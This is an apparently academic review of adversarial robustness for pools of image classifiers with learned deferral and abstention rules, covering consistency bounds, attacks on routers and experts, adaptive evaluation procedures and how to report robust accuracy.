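A low surrogate loss is useful only if it also means a low deferral loss. A consistency bound limits how far apart the two can be. Let u₁ be the amount by which the predictor's training loss exceeds the lowest possible value, and let u₂ be the same for the rule's surrogate loss. Mao proves that, with logistic losses in both stages and networks flexible enough to reach the lowest values,

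excess deferral loss ≤ √(2u₁) + (1 + M) √(2u₂/m)

The left side is the amount by which the system's average deferral loss exceeds the lowest achievable. M and m are the sums, over the experts, of the highest and lowest values that 1 − cⱼ can take. The excess shrinks to zero as u₁ and u₂ do, so with enough data and training the surrogate leads to the best possible rule.

The bound can be loose for a rule that is only nearly optimal. Suppose there are two experts whose costs lie between 0 and 0.8, so M = 2 and m = 0.4. If the predictor is as good as possible and the surrogate loss is within 0.001 of its minimum, the excess deferral loss could be as high as 3√0.005, or 0.21. If an expert's error costs the full 1, m is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Mao's bound for another surrogate, the mean absolute error loss, avoids this problem. Its second term is (J + 1)u₂, or 0.003 in this example.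 However, networks are usually harder to train with that loss.

The bound compares the learned rule with the best rule for the same models and the same distribution of inputs. It does not guarantee any particular accuracy, because all the models may be poor. It also does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses after the rule is trained.

### Mao's experiments on clean pictures

Mao tested the two-stage method with a very small network, ResNet-4, as the predictor and another as the rule. The experts were three progressively larger networks, ResNet-10, ResNet-16 and ResNet-28. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, averaged over three runs.

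| Data | Fees | Predictor alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 70.56% | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 70.56% | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |
| SVHN | none | 91.12% | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
| SVHN | 0.10 to 0.14 | 91.12% | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |

Without penalties for deferral, deferring to three experts raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.1 percentage points. With penalties, the gain fell to 1.9 points, because a penalty of 0.3 makes deferral worthwhile only when the expert's probability of being right is at least 30 percentage points higher than the predictor's. Mao notes that developers usually have to find suitable penalties by trying different values on held-out data.

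The table compares results with those of the predictor alone, not with those of the largest expert alone. When deferral carries no penalty, a developer could run ResNet-28 on every image, so the table does not separate the benefit of choosing the right model for each image from the benefit of using larger networks.

These experts also differ in capacity rather than training ε, which makes it easier to choose between them. A larger network usually does at least as well on most images, so the rule mainly has to identify where the improvement justifies using it. In a pool of models trained at different ε, the best choice depends instead on whether someone has perturbed the image, which the attacker can try to hide.

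### Training the rule for a pool

In this invented example, a pool has three networks of equal size, trained at ε = 0, 4/255 and 8/255, and there is no added penalty for using any of them. Their accuracies are 95%, 88% and 80% on clean images, and 0%, 42% and 52% on images attacked at 8/255.

If the builder trains the rule on clean pictures only, the best probabilities are proportional to 0.95, 0.88 and 0.80, which gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, so the ordinary network gets the highest probability. Because the training data contain no attacked pictures, the rule may learn exceptions only for clean pictures on which a robust network does better. An attacker would not need to target this rule, because it would send most attacked pictures to the ordinary network, which would get them wrong.

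Adding attacked images to the training data changes the models' average losses. We assume for now that the rule cannot distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The table gives each model's accuracy on the mixture of clean and attacked images.

| Share of pictures attacked | ε = 0 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% | ε = 0 |
| 10% | 85.5% | 83.4% | 77.2% | ε = 0 |
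| 25% | 71.3% | 76.5% | 73.0% | ε = 4/255 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 65.0% | 66.0% | ε = 8/255 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 52.0% | ε = 8/255 |

The rule switches to the network trained at 4/255 when about 14% of the pictures are attacked, and to the one trained at 8/255 when about 44% are. In each row, it sends every picture to a single network, so the pool does no better than that network alone.

The pool becomes useful when the rule can detect an attack. If half the pictures are attacked and the rule always sends clean ones to the ordinary network and attacked ones to the network trained at 8/255, the system is right on 73.5% of all pictures, compared with 66.0% for the best single network. If the rule detects only a share q of the attacked pictures and sends the rest to the ordinary network, accuracy is 47.5% + q × 26%, which is better than the single network only if q is above 71%. The builder has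 to measure q under an attack also designed to fool the rule.

The same comparison would include the option to abstain. If an abstention counts as 0.4 of an error, the system should abstain on every picture it recognises as attacked, because even its best network gets 48% of them wrong.

The choice of attack used to perturb the training pictures also matters. Computing the surrogate requires every network's answer on the same perturbed picture, but a perturbation designed against the network trained at 8/255 may leave the ordinary network's answer correct. A rule trained on many such pictures would learn to assign attacked pictures to the ordinary network. Perturbations designed only against the ordinary network could make the robust networks seem almost always correct. It is probably better to attack the system as a whole and generate new perturbations as the rule changes, as adversarial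 training does for a single network.

### Attacks on the deferral rule

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks that perturb an input to change which model answers it. Their surrogate is similar to Mao's but gives model j a weight τⱼ, the sum of all the other models' costs, so a model has a high weight when the others do badly. They define two attacks, written here for the logistic loss.

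untargeted: choose δ to maximise −Σⱼ τⱼ log sⱼ(x + δ)

targeted at model t: choose δ to minimise −log s_t(x + δ)

The untargeted attack lowers the probabilities of choosing the models that should answer. The targeted attack sends the input to a model the attacker chooses, such as the weakest one or one whose owner charges per query and shares the proceeds with the attacker.

An attacker may also want inputs sent to the better model. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that altered images can make cascades of multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, defer more queries to the larger and more expensive model.

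Montreuil and colleagues' defence is called SARD. It trains the rule on the usual surrogate plus a penalty for instability. For each model j, let Dⱼ(x) be the list of differences between the rule's score for j and its scores for the other models. The penalty is

ν · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖Dⱼ(x + δ) − Dⱼ(x)‖

where ν sets its strength. If no permitted perturbation changes these differences much, the choice of model can change only where two scores are already close.

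The SARD experiment used CIFAR-100, with a small network as the main model and three simulated experts. Each expert had a 94% chance of being right on its assigned classes, and expert 3 was assigned only a few. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Rule trained with | Clean | Untargeted attack | Sent to expert 1 | Sent to expert 2 | Sent to expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao's two-stage method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
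| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

SARD lowers clean accuracy by 5.8 points but prevents most of the damage, especially when the attacker aims for the weak expert. Results were similar on two other tasks. When the task was predicting California house prices, the untargeted attack raised the typical error of an earlier deferral method from 0.17 to 0.29, while SARD's stayed at 0.17. When it was detecting objects in photographs, the attack reduced an earlier method's mean average precision, a standard score for this task, from 44.4 to 9.7, while SARD's fell only from 43.9 to 39.0.

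Montreuil and colleagues also prove a consistency bound for a worst-case version of the deferral loss. Their formula simplifies for a single picture.

- If no permitted perturbation changes the choice of model, the loss is the chosen model's cost.
- If some permitted perturbation changes it, the loss is the sum of all the models' costs.

The formula evaluates all these costs at the clean picture. Montreuil and colleagues explain that the attack targets the rule, so the models' predictions stay the same, and that the owner can defend each model separately beforehand. This is reasonable when the experts are people, since a doctor would read a slightly perturbed scan the same way as the original. The simulated experts on CIFAR-100 also have fixed chances of being right, whatever the perturbation.

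The assumption fails for a pool. Suppose all three networks label a clean picture correctly, so all their costs are 0. A perturbation of 8/255 then makes the rule pick the ordinary network and makes that network return the wrong class. The worst-case formula still gives a loss of 0, because it uses the costs from the clean picture.

### One perturbation against the rule and the model

A pool needs a loss in which the same perturbation reaches both the rule and the chosen model. The joint worst-case loss of a rule r is

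W_ε(r) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of c_k(x + δ, y) ], where k = r(x + δ)

The attacker's perturbation δ affects both which model k answers and that model's cost. If the rule can abstain, the cost of abstaining can depend on the size of δ, as in Chen and colleagues' total robust loss. An image counts as safe only if the chosen model is right at every permitted perturbation, though the chosen model may differ between perturbations.

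For example, suppose that inputs are points on a line, the clean input is at 0 and ε is 1. A rule sends inputs above 0.4 to an ordinary network and all others to a robust network that classifies every input between -1 and 1 correctly. The table compares the joint loss with two versions of Montreuil and colleagues' formula. One uses the clean costs, as theirs does, and the other uses each network's highest cost within ε of the clean input.

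| Where the ordinary network errs | Joint loss | Formula with clean costs | Formula with worst costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the ordinary network is wrong on inputs above 0.7, an attacker can cause an error by moving the input to 0.8, where the rule picks that network. If the ordinary network is wrong only between 0.1 and 0.3, the rule sends all those inputs to the robust network, and the system is right everywhere. Clean costs omit the error in the first case, while worst costs include an error in the second case that cannot happen.

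### Which guarantees carry over

Mao's bound holds for any fixed distribution of inputs, including one that contains perturbed pictures. If the builder perturbs pictures by a fixed attack procedure and records every network's answer on each one, the bound applies to the average loss on pictures that procedure produces. It does not apply to the maximum in the joint loss, because an attacker who sees the finished rule can choose other perturbations.

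Montreuil and colleagues' bound accounts for the attacker's choice of perturbation only in its effect on the rule, and its formula uses the models' clean costs. Replacing these with each model's worst cost under attack would give a value that is never lower than the joint loss, since an attacked image always goes to some model and its cost is at most that model's worst. Their theorem seems to require only that costs be bounded and not negative, so it would probably apply to the new costs, though Montreuil and colleagues do not take this step.

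This version has two drawbacks in practice. An attack may underestimate a network's worst cost. Ordinary networks also have a worst cost of 1 on nearly every picture, so the rule would learn to avoid them, and the pool would lose the clean accuracy they were included to provide.

Training on the joint loss alone would have a similar effect, because a worst-case loss gives no credit for being right on a clean picture if some perturbation of it causes an error. A builder who wants both kinds of accuracy would have to combine the two losses:

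(1 − λ) · average clean loss + λ · W_ε(r)

In the invented example, if the rule must pick the same network for every picture, the best choice should still change at λ of about 14% and 44%. A better rule would use the ordinary network only on pictures that an attacker could not have produced from a picture of another class, but recognising such pictures is about as hard as classifying robustly.

A certificate for the whole system would have to cover both the choice of network and that network's answer, as with Wong and colleagues' cascade. A consistency bound for the joint loss would need a surrogate loss whose costs change with the perturbation, and neither Mao nor Montreuil and colleagues provide such a surrogate.

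### Measured attacks on routers and experts

Experiments on mixture-of-experts networks come closer to the joint loss. These networks contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts to use for each input. The same perturbation reaches both the router and the experts, although the experts are usually trained together with the router rather than fixed like the models in a pool.

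*Robust Experts* (2025) compares learned routers with the simplest alternative, sending every image to the same expert. The networks were adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. On clean images, the learned router did better, although the gain was clear only with 32 experts. Under a PGD attack, most of the routers did not achieve the highest accuracy, so using one good expert would often have been better.

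Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, separately attacked the parts of a network that had four ResNet-18 experts and no adversarial training. In each test on CIFAR-10, they designed a perturbation of up to 8/255 against one part and then applied it to the whole network.

| Perturbation designed against | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
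|---|---|---|
| Router only | 54.67% | 55.20% |
| Experts only | 3.11% | 2.95% |
| Whole network | 52.54% | 14.25% |

They conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The last row also shows that attacking the whole system can be an unreliable way to measure its robustness. An attacker may use any perturbation within the limit, including those designed against the experts alone, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 2.95%. PGD on the whole network overestimated that accuracy by about 50 points, perhaps because the router's changing choices made the gradients less useful.

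Adversarial training of the whole mixture was unstable, and both clean and robust accuracy dropped suddenly between the 80th and 90th passes through the training data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the router switching to experts that had received little adversarial training. They added a loss term that keeps the router's second choice stable under attack, which raised accuracy under PGD from 53.74% to 69.09% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. The 69.09% may be far too high, because PGD gave a badly wrong estimate of the earlier network's robustness. The reasoning still applies to a pool of models, where any model that the attacker can make the rule choose has to be robust.

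Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this directly in *Robust CurveMoE*, with experts that specialise in different norms rather than different values of ε. They trained one network against ℓ∞ attacks and another against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes to a picture, and then trained a path of intermediate networks between the two. They used four networks from this path as the experts, one each for clean pictures and for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

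To limit specialisation, they scored each network on the path by its lowest accuracy across the three norms. A network could supply an expert only if its score was within a set tolerance of the best. They then ran an ℓ∞ attack designed both to make the router choose the ℓ1 expert and to make that expert misclassify the image.

| Data and ℓ∞ attack ε | Tolerance | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the combined attack |
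|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 2 points | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 10 points | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | 2 points | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | 5 points | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | 10 points | 47.53% | 15.67% |

More specialised experts scored higher under AutoAttack but much lower under the combined attack. With a tolerance of 10 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 32 points. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend the strictest tolerance they tried.

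Their finding is a problem for the pool proposal because an ordinary network is an extreme specialist, and a tolerance of even 10 points would exclude it. The least robust model in a pool may have to be one trained at a small ε, such as 2/255 or 4/255, which would reduce the possible gain in clean accuracy.

### Whether anyone has tested the full proposal

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a deferral rule over fixed models with different training ε. In related work, *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) trains a router to recognise attacks on graphs, such as networks of linked documents or people. It treats strong disagreement between experts as a sign that someone has altered a node, and trains the router to rely more on robust experts for that node. Disagreement might also help detect attacks on images, but the system would have to run several models to measure it,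 and an attacker could try to make them agree.

The nearest experiment with image classifiers is by Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*. They started with nine ResNet-18 networks.

- One trained on clean pictures.
- Four trained against FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, with ε drawn at random from 0.01 to 0.09 (about 3/255 to 23/255).
- Four trained against PGD at 8/255, with the number of steps drawn at random from 10 to 50.

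A small gating network takes the image as input and assigns a weight to each of the nine networks, and the system returns the class with the highest weighted sum of scores. After separate training, all nine networks and the gate were trained together on a mixture of clean, FGSM and PGD images. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| System | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.09 | 10-step PGD, ε = 8/255 |
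|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 92.35% | 40.97% | 11.00% | 37.72% |
| ResNet-18 trained against PGD | 87.99% | 41.46% | 9.78% | 58.74% |
| Nine networks with a gate | 91.19% | 74.76% | 41.24% | 65.51% |

The gated system is more accurate than either single network under every attack, and its clean accuracy is only 1.2 points below the ordinary network's. If these results held up, they would be good evidence for combining models trained differently.

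The accuracies reported under PGD, however, are probably much too high. An undefended network kept 37.72% accuracy, though PGD at this size normally reduces it to about zero. The network trained against PGD was right on 58.74% of pictures under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, but on only 41.46% under a slightly smaller single-step attack at 0.03. A working ten-step attack should do at least as much damage as one step of about the same size. Meymani and Razavi-Far computed gradients through the gate and all nine networks, but this does not help if the attack is weak. Running PGD for 100 steps with three restarts lowered the gated system's accuracy only to 64.2%, and the undefended network still kept 37.07%.

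Even with a stronger attack, this experiment would not test the proposal. No network has its own training ε, since the four FGSM networks all drew from the same range and the four PGD networks all used 8/255. Joint training then changed all nine networks. The system also averages its networks on every picture and never defers to one of them or abstains. Running all nine takes about nine times the computation of a single ResNet-18. The main comparison is with single networks and earlier mixtures, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the gate, and a plain average of nine robust networks might do nearly as well.

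A direct test would need little training because researchers have already trained suitable networks at several values of ε. A builder could keep these networks fixed and train only a small rule that assigns inputs to them, using clean and attacked images. Most of the effort would go into attacking the combined system.

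## Testing the whole system against an informed attacker

A pool of models gives an attacker more targets than a single network, and one perturbation can target the models, the deferral rule and the abstention rule together. Researchers have often overestimated how robust much simpler defences were. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three studies in which adaptive attacks defeated ten detection methods, seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, and thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020.

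### The test procedure

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out general rules for testing defences. They lead to roughly this procedure for a pool of models.

1. Fix the norm and the attack ε values before running any attack. Include the pool's training ε values and at least one value above all of them.
2. State what the attacker knows and wants, and which changes to the input the test allows.
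3. List the ways in which the system can fail, and design an attack for each.
4. Run every perturbed input through the complete system, with its real thresholds and switches, and save the result.
5. Count an input as robust at a given ε only if every attack at that ε fails.

An attacker can use a larger ε than any used to train the pool, and confidence thresholds often fail there. Testing at very large ε also checks whether the attack works. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey, so no system can do better than guessing. If a system still seems to label most pictures correctly at that size, the attack is faulty. A system that abstains might decline every grey picture, so its share of wrong answers need not reach 100% until ε = 1, when the attacker can swap in a clean picture of another class.

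Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. For a pool, this includes every model's weights, the deferral rule and the abstention thresholds. The owner may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a hidden threshold probably doesn't, because enough queries would reveal it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that even attackers who can only query a system can bypass leading defences that post-process a model's output, by adapting to them.

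A system with two models and ten classes can fail in 19 ways on each picture, because either model can return any of nine wrong classes or the system can abstain. To cause a wrong answer, a single perturbation must make the rule choose a model, make that model return a wrong class and avoid triggering an abstention. Attacks on individual parts are still useful if the tester scores them on the complete system. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' mixture of experts, perturbations designed against the experts alone did more damage than those designed against the whole network.

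The last step of the procedure takes the worst result for each input before averaging:

robust accuracy = average over inputs of ( min over attacks of 1 if the system is right, 0 if not )

Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 inputs. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If the attacks break entirely different inputs, the correct figure is 20%.

### Why standard attacks miss failures

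Suppose a pool contains models A and B, and a tester attacks each one separately on a picture of a cat. The attack on A finds a perturbation that makes A return "dog", but the rule sends the perturbed picture to B, which returns "cat". The attack on B finds a perturbation that fools B, but the rule sends that picture to A, which also returns "cat". The tester counts the picture as robust, although a third perturbation, which neither attack searched for, might make the rule choose B and also make B return "dog".

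A standard attack on the system's final output can also miss adversarial examples. Gradient attacks measure how a tiny change to the picture affects the output. For almost every tiny change, the deferral rule keeps choosing the same model, so the gradient of its choice is zero. The attack gets a gradient from the model that is answering, but no information about how to make the rule choose the other model. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient does not lead to them.

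Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network. For each class, the defence ranks the layers' adjusted scores and keeps the third highest. Zhang and colleagues replaced this ranking with a plain average, attacked the modified system and applied the resulting perturbations to the original, which lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the defence's random choices, taking more attack steps and changing the loss lowered it further, to 11.3%.

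Random choices can cause even larger overestimates. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a system that picks one of three networks at random for each query. Each network's gradients were misleading, and the random choice defeated the attacks that do not use gradients. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss.

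A majority vote has no gradient either. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compares two attacks on a vote among three differently trained networks. The usual attack adds up the networks' raw scores and attacks the sum. The paper's own attack targets, at each step, the network that gives the true class the lowest probability among those that are still right.

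The table gives accuracy under attacks of about 8/255.

| System | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |
| Random choice of three networks, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Majority vote of three networks, CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | 57.3% |

The standard attack in every row is AutoAttack, and in the last row it is applied to the summed scores. The vote lost the least, probably because all three of its members had ordinary adversarial training.

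### Smooth stand-ins for hard decisions

An attacker can get around a hard decision by attacking a smooth copy of the system. If the deferral rule gives model j a score rⱼ(x), the copy can average the models' class probabilities with weights

wⱼ(x) = exp(rⱼ(x)/T) / Σₖ exp(rₖ(x)/T)

If two models score 2.0 and 1.5, the real rule uses only the first. The copy gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38 at T = 1, and 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.1. A large T gives more useful gradients but a less accurate copy, so the tester should try several values of T.

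An abstention threshold t on a score M(x) can become

a(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(M(x) − t)/T))

which is close to 1 when the system answers and close to 0 when it abstains. To make model j answer with the wrong class c, the attack can then maximise

log wⱼ(x + δ) + log pⱼ,c(x + δ) + log a(x + δ)

where pⱼ,c is the probability that model j gives to class c. The logarithms direct the attack towards whichever condition is furthest from being met. If the three values are 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, their logarithms are −4.6, −0.1 and −0.1, so the attack can gain most by changing the choice of model. To force an abstention, it can maximise log(1 − a(x + δ)).

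Some systems contain a step, such as a search or a filter, that has no useful gradient and no obvious smooth version. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real step to get the output, but uses a simpler substitute to compute the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the step changed nothing.

The smooth copy serves only to find perturbations. A perturbation counts as a success only if it works on the real system.

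### Attacking consistency-based rejection

Chen and colleagues designed attacks specifically for CPR, which abstains if the network labels an input z differently from T(z), the point where CPR's short search ends. Inner attacks look for a needless abstention within αε, the distance at which abstaining still counts as an error. Outer attacks look for an accepted error anywhere within ε. If hⱼ(z) is the probability that the network gives to class j, the main objectives are

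inner, low confidence: maximise −log maxⱼ hⱼ(z)

inner, disagreement: maximise log hⱼ(z) − log hⱼ(T(z)), for each class j

outer: maximise log hⱼ(z) + log hⱼ(T(z)), for each wrong class j

Lowering the network's confidence helps force an abstention because CPR's search can then easily find a different label. Another inner attack lowers confidence at both z and T(z). The outer attack must make the network predict the same wrong class at both points, or CPR will abstain.

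Two parts of these objectives need smooth approximations. For the maximum over classes, Chen and colleagues use (1/τ) log Σᵢ exp(τuᵢ), where the uᵢ are the network's raw scores and τ = 100. For T(z), they use BPDA, computing the gradient as if T(z) equaled z. This substitution is reasonable on CIFAR-10, where the search radius is small.

The table shows robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, so abstaining on a perturbed picture carries no penalty. AT stands for standard adversarial training.

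| Outer attack | SVHN, AT | SVHN, TRADES | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 64.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| Confident error at z | 57.5% | 63.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| Confident error at z and T(z) | 56.7% | 62.9% | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| All three, worst result per picture | 55.8% | 62.0% | 56.7% | 57.1% |

AutoAttack searches only for a wrong label, so its perturbed images may land just past the decision boundary, where CPR abstains. Most of the improvement here comes from aiming for a confident error, and attacking T(z) as well adds less than a percentage point. Attacking both z and T(z) matters more on MNIST, where CPR searches much further from the input. For the TRADES network, the error rate was 1.9% under AutoAttack, 1.6% when the attack aimed for confidence only at z, and 4.2% when it aimed for confidence at both.

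No inner attack was best everywhere. On MNIST, with every abstention counted as an error, the disagreement attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.4% for the TRADES network but 65.8% for the adversarially trained one. An attack that lowered confidence at both points reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 12.3%. Testing with the disagreement attack alone would have overestimated that network's robustness by more than 50 percentage points.

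On CIFAR-10, the strongest outer attack takes roughly 300,000 gradient computations per picture. Chen and colleagues ran 200 steps from each of five starting points with each of three step sizes. Over nine wrong classes this makes 27,000 steps per picture, and each step has to repeat CPR's ten-step search. Testing a pool of models would take even more computation, because each model needs its own attacks.

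They also re-tested confidence-calibrated training (CCAT) on CIFAR-10. The attack from the original CCAT paper left 43.7% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 and 38.2% at 16/255. An attack that tried each wrong class separately, with several step sizes, lowered these figures to 27.7% and 8.8%.

### Checking the attack

A failed attack may mean that the system is robust or that the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks. The attack's success rate should never fall as ε grows, and an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference. Attacks that use gradients should beat those that do not, on each input as well as on average. If they don't, the system is probably masking its gradients. In Meymani and Razavi-Far's results, for example, the attack with many steps does not beat the one with a single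 step.

A tester can also try the attack on a system that is certain to fail. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues applied an existing test to a defence, retraining the network's last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found adversarial examples for only 60% of the inputs. For a pool, the tester could add a model that returns a wrong class whenever the deferral rule chooses it, and check that the attack triggers that deferral.

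Attacks can be too strong as well as too weak. The first version of the same evaluation measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output, so the total could far exceed the 8/255 limit. For the corrected version, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saved the perturbed images to disk and scored them with a separate script.

### Automated attacks

AI agents can take over some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. The best agent broke 21% of the defences. Another agent broke 75% of 24 simplified defences written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. Adding a published attack on the defence to the agent's instructions helped little.

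Those results are from early 2025, and AI agents have become much better at long programming tasks since then. Current agents would probably break more of the defences. Builders can use these agents to look for attacks before releasing a system, though an agent's failure to find one is only weak evidence of robustness.

### Scoring an example

The counts below are invented and describe a system of two networks tested on 1,000 inputs. The first network, trained at 8/255, answers some inputs and defers the rest to the second, trained at 4/255, which answers or abstains.

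Under attack, each input is scored by its worst result across all the attacks. It is "wrong" if any attack produced a wrong class, "abstained" if none did but at least one led to an abstention, and "correct" otherwise. "Deferred" overlaps with these categories and includes every input that the first network handed to another network under at least one attack.

| Attack ε | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Of these, abstained when clean | Deferred |
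|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 880 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 150 |
| 4/255 | 640 | 180 | 180 | 50 | 420 |
| 8/255 | 440 | 360 | 200 | 30 | 650 |
| 16/255 | 120 | 780 | 100 | 10 | 900 |

On clean inputs, the system abstains on 7.0% and is right on 88.0%. It is right on 94.6% of the 930 inputs it answers.

At 8/255, robust accuracy is 44.0% if every abstention counts as an error. If abstaining on a perturbed input carries no penalty, the errors are the 360 wrong answers and the 30 inputs on which the system abstained even without an attack, so robust accuracy with detection is 61.0%. The attacker forced the other 170 abstentions. If each of these carries a penalty of 0.3, the total loss is 0.390 + 0.170 × 0.3 = 0.441.

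The next table compares the system with a hypothetical single network that never abstains and uses the same amount of computation. The last column gives the penalty for a forced abstention at which the two would be equally good.

| Attack ε | System, abstentions as errors | System, free when perturbed | Single network | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% | – |
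| 4/255 | 64.0% | 77.0% | 70.0% | 0.54 |
| 8/255 | 44.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% | 0.53 |
| 16/255 | 12.0% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 0.33 |

The system is better under attack only if a forced abstention is less than about half as bad as an error, or a third as bad at a perturbation size of 16/255.

These totals are not enough to score a system when the penalty for abstaining depends on the size of the perturbation. Suppose abstaining counts as an error for perturbations up to 4/255 but not for larger ones. An input then passes at 8/255 if no attack up to 8/255 produces a wrong class and none up to 4/255 forces an abstention. The pass rate could be anywhere from 48% to 61%, depending on how many of the inputs with forced abstentions at 4/255 were misclassified at 8/255. The tester therefore has to save the results for each input.

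With 1,000 inputs, the 61.0% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. With 100 inputs, the margin would be almost 10 points. A test on 100 inputs is enough to detect a drop from 62% to 11%, as in the ensemble-everything-everywhere test, but not a gain of two or three points from adding a model.

### Comparing systems at equal compute

A pool should beat the best single system that uses the same amount of computation, not just its own members. The example system runs 1.15 networks per clean input on average, and an attacker can raise this to 1.65 at 8/255 by forcing deferrals. CPR with ten steps takes about 32 times as much computation as a single prediction, so if each network also ran it, a clean input would take as much as about 37 predictions. A fair comparison would then include a much larger network or an average of several dozen small ones.

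Most of an apparent gain can disappear when the baseline changes. The vote that Devvrit and colleagues tested had 57.3% robust accuracy, 2.5 points more than its best member. But summing the scores of three TRADES networks, which takes about the same computation, gave 56.4%, so the vote's gain over that baseline was only 0.9 points.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) made a similar comparison for nine defences that adjust the input or the model while the system is running. It lists each defence's running time and the robust accuracy of the underlying network without the defence. Five of the nine had robust accuracies well below 50%, lower than those of good ordinary robust networks, even moderately sized ones. According to *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), such defences need at least twice, and sometimes 500 times, as much computation per prediction.

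### What to report

A report on a pool should give readers enough information to recalculate its scores under their own costs. It should contain:

- the norm, the attack ε values and what the attacker knows
- the number of correct, wrong, abstained and deferred inputs at each ε, with the result for each input in a separate file
- the abstention rate on clean inputs, and how it and clean accuracy change with the threshold
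- how the tester counted abstentions, with scores for both extremes (every abstention an error, and free on perturbed inputs)
- results for each model alone, for a plain average of the models, and for the best single network with the same abstention rule
- the computation per input, both clean and under attack, and results for a baseline that uses the same amount
- every attack's objective, step sizes, number of steps and restarts, and the results of the checks on the attack
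- the code and trained models, with a simple command that runs the complete system on one input.

CPR's CIFAR-10 results show why a report needs both the abstention rate and the scoring method. With the adversarially trained network, CPR raised accuracy on the clean pictures it answered from 84.8% to 89.1%. But it abstained on 9.6% of clean pictures, so the share of all clean pictures it got right fell to 80.5%. At perturbation size 8/255, CPR had 56.7% robust accuracy when abstention was free, but at most 44.4% when every abstention counted as an error. The network alone had 47.6%.
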